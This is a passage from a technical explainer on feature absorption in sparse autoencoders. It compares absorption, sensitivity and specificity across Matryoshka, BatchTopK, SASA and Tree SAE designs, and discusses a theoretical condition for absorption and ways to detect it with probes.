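Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate was higher in wider autoencoders and in those with a lower L0.

The first-letter latents had high specificity and low sensitivity at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. This is plausibly because the autoencoder benefits more from leaving out a redundant latent when few can fire, whereas when many can fire, some do so on weak evidence, often incorrectly.

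The best compromise, measured by $F_1$, was an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0, so no single setting suits all 26 letters. Tuning L0 can reduce absorption, but beyond some point the loss of specificity outweighs the gain in sensitivity.

*SynthSAEBench* found the same trade-off in artificial data, where the true concepts are known. The data contain 16,384 concepts, of which 10,880 belong to hierarchies where a child concept can occur only with its parent. The benchmark's autoencoders have 4,096 latents. As L0 rose from 15 to 45, sensitivity increased and specificity fell in all the autoencoder designs.

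| Detector | Specificity | Sensitivity | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Best autoencoder design (Matryoshka) | depends on L0 | depends on L0 | about 0.88 at best |

If a latent with an $F_1$ of 0.88 had perfect specificity, its sensitivity would be 79%.

Every concept in these data is a single direction, so the errors can't come from concepts with a more complicated form, a common explanation for autoencoders' poor results on language models. But the gap between 0.88 and 0.97 has causes other than absorption. With four times as many concepts as latents, the autoencoders also tend to mix correlated concepts in one latent, which is called hedging. The comparison also somewhat favours the probes, because each probe's threshold was tuned to maximize its $F_1$, while the latents' thresholds were zero. Tuning the latents' thresholds in the same way would show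 how much of the gap remains.

### Matryoshka autoencoders and other remedies

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training loss to remove the reward for absorption. They put the latents in a fixed order and train nested groups of them, each of which must rebuild the activation vector without help from later latents:

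$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of group sizes. (The full loss has another term that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive.) Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in a later one. If the general latent fires on "short", the first group fails to reconstruct only $f_2$, and the squared error is 1. If the general latent doesn't fire, the error is 2. Its failure to fire therefore makes the first group's reconstruction worse, even if the later latent fully compensates. This protection doesn't extend to two latents that enter at the same group size, because every reconstruction in the loss then includes both or neither.

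On artificial data with known hierarchies, the parent latents in a Matryoshka autoencoder kept firing when their children did, while those in a standard autoencoder stopped. Matryoshka autoencoders also reduce absorption in language models, but by less. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and report that hierarchical designs beat the others by 30 to 40% on several measures, including absorption. Absorption got worse in every design as width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, but only slightly in the Matryoshka ones. The Matryoshka designs' advantage across the benchmark often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and at the usual L0 values they reconstructed activations less accurately than the best alternatives.

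Results on GPT-2 small are less consistent. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) found clearly less absorption in Matryoshka autoencoders than in TopK ones. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) compared both with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that lets the number of firing latents differ between tokens. On the first-letter task, BatchTopK had the least full absorption of the three standard designs, at 21.4%. Different L0 values may explain part of the difference, since Dalili and Mahdavi used 120 and Cao and colleagues used 32 to 80.

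Dalili and Mahdavi also measured absorption for ten families of concepts, including months, countries, colors and animals. Their design, SASA, replaces single latents with groups of six that switch on and off together.

| Design | Average absorption, concept families | Reconstruction score | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 52.7% | 99.6% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK | 55.2% | 99.7% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka | 46.4% | 99.6% | 88.4% |
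| SASA | 23.9% | 98.7% | 83.2% |

Matryoshka's absorption is about a sixth lower than BatchTopK's. TopK's average absorption varied too much between three training runs to rank it against either. SASA's absorption is about half of Matryoshka's, but its scoring treats a whole group as one unit, so it has six directions to cover a family instead of one. With groups of two, its absorption rose to 43.4%, close to Matryoshka's, so much of the gain seems to depend on group size. A larger group is also harder to describe in a short label, which probably explains the lower label score.

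The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues assigns specific latents to general parent latents and sets a specific latent to zero unless its parent is also firing. This rules out full absorption within an assigned pair, though a specific latent can still absorb a concept from a latent that isn't its parent. The Tree SAE had similar absorption scores to Matryoshka autoencoders and better reconstruction, but its rigid structure left many latents that never fired.

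None of these designs eliminates absorption, and reducing it doesn't guarantee high sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell as width increased, even in the Matryoshka autoencoders they tested.

### When one shared latent is the cheaper code

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a condition for a related effect, in which one general latent replaces several specific ones. Take a family such as fruit, with a shared direction $v$ of length 1. Each member has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $r_i$ is its own perpendicular direction and $\alpha$ is the size of the difference. If $k$ members are present at once, there are two simple ways to encode them:

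- Using $k$ specific latents gives a perfect reconstruction. At a penalty of $\lambda$ per firing latent, the cost is $\lambda k$.
- Using one "fruit" latent costs only one $\lambda$ but loses the differences between the members, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$.

The general latent is cheaper when $\alpha^2 k + \lambda \le \lambda k$, or

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the penalty has to reach 0.5 if two members are present, but only 0.33 if four are. With one member, the condition never holds, because the two codes use the same number of latents and the specific one is more accurate.

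The condition therefore doesn't explain why the "starts with S" latent fails to fire on "short". Only one word is present at a time, and the general latent is the one that stays inactive. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues make the same point in an appendix, where they distinguish three meanings of "absorption" and note that the theorem covers only which latents the autoencoder contains.

Tests on artificial data support the condition. In a direct calculation of the losses, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted penalty in all 30 settings. This result mainly confirms the algebra, since the calculation didn't involve training. Trained TopK autoencoders switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

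The evidence from a real model, Pythia-160m, is mixed. Before running the main test, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues registered a prediction that absorption would have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with the estimated threshold across 50 word families. The correlation was +0.41. They traced much of the discrepancy to the measure's dependence on family size and developed a new measure that compares decoder directions. They finalized it before applying it to unseen families, where it gave correlations of −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. Randomly regrouped families didn't reproduce these results. The second test is good evidence that decoder directions reflect word families in the predicted order, but the conclusion can easily change with the measure, and neither test estimates any latent's sensitivity.

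### From letters to meanings

First letters are a convenient test case because every word has exactly one, and a program can check it. But they are unusual because a model seldom needs a word's first letter, whereas it often uses concepts such as "animal" or "woman". A word also fully determines its first letter, but it often has several possible meanings.

Absorption requires only that a specific concept reliably implies a general one, so it should also occur with meanings. Bussmann and colleagues found a clear example in a small model trained on children's stories. In an autoencoder with 300 latents, one latent fires on "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". In an autoencoder with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent does not fire on "Lily", which has its own latent.

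Absorption should be weaker when the child concept sometimes occurs without its parent. When Chanin and colleagues let this happen 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 of its normal strength when both concepts were present, instead of not firing at all. Absorption may therefore be partial more often for meanings than for letters. Dalili and Mahdavi's results for BatchTopK fit this. Average absorption was 25.3% and full absorption 21.4% on first letters, compared with 55.2% and 29.6% on concept families. But an autoencoder for Mistral 7B had average absorption of 66.1% and full absorption of only 17.0% on letters, so the pattern isn't general.

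The family figures may also include something other than absorption. Dalili and Mahdavi show that the months form a ring in Mistral 7B's activations, and a ring needs at least two dimensions. A single "month" latent can't capture it, so several latents would have to share it even if training did not reward skipping a concept. First-letter rates show that absorption is common, but they are a poor estimate of how often it affects a particular semantic latent.

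### Finding absorption without a probe

The usual ways of inspecting a latent don't reveal absorption. The examples that make latent 6510 fire all begin with S, and those for latent 1085 all contain "short", so both labels look right. The reconstruction is also accurate. The general latent can fail to fire on ordinary words, because a word has to be fairly common to get its own latent. A researcher who looks for misses only among unusual or borderline cases could overlook these failures.

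Looking for latents that fire together doesn't help much either. Earlier work identified parent and child latents by checking whether the parent fires whenever the child does. A fully absorbed pair fails this check because the two never fire on the same token. Unrelated pairs can also pass. Cao and colleagues describe a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" that fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so it appeared to be the parent of a latent for politics. Another latent fired on 20% of all tokens and appeared to be the parent of almost everything.

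To filter out such pairs, they train a probe on each child latent's own firings, which requires no human labels, and check whether the parent's decoder direction is among the five closest to the probe's. The same idea might help find absorption. A probe trained on the tokens where latent 1085 fires should pick up the S direction along with the meaning of "short". If a general latent points in a similar direction but never fires on those tokens, latent 1085 may have absorbed it there. Chanin and colleagues also suggest looking for latents whose encoder and decoder directions differ, because absorption causes this, though they note that other things can too.

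For a single label, training a probe is more reliable. A researcher who has measured sensitivity already has instances of the concept from a rule, a judge model or a set of generated texts. They can train the probe on some of these and use the rest to look for absorption. The probe will learn any consistent mistakes the detector makes, so someone still has to read the tokens on which the probe and the latent disagree.
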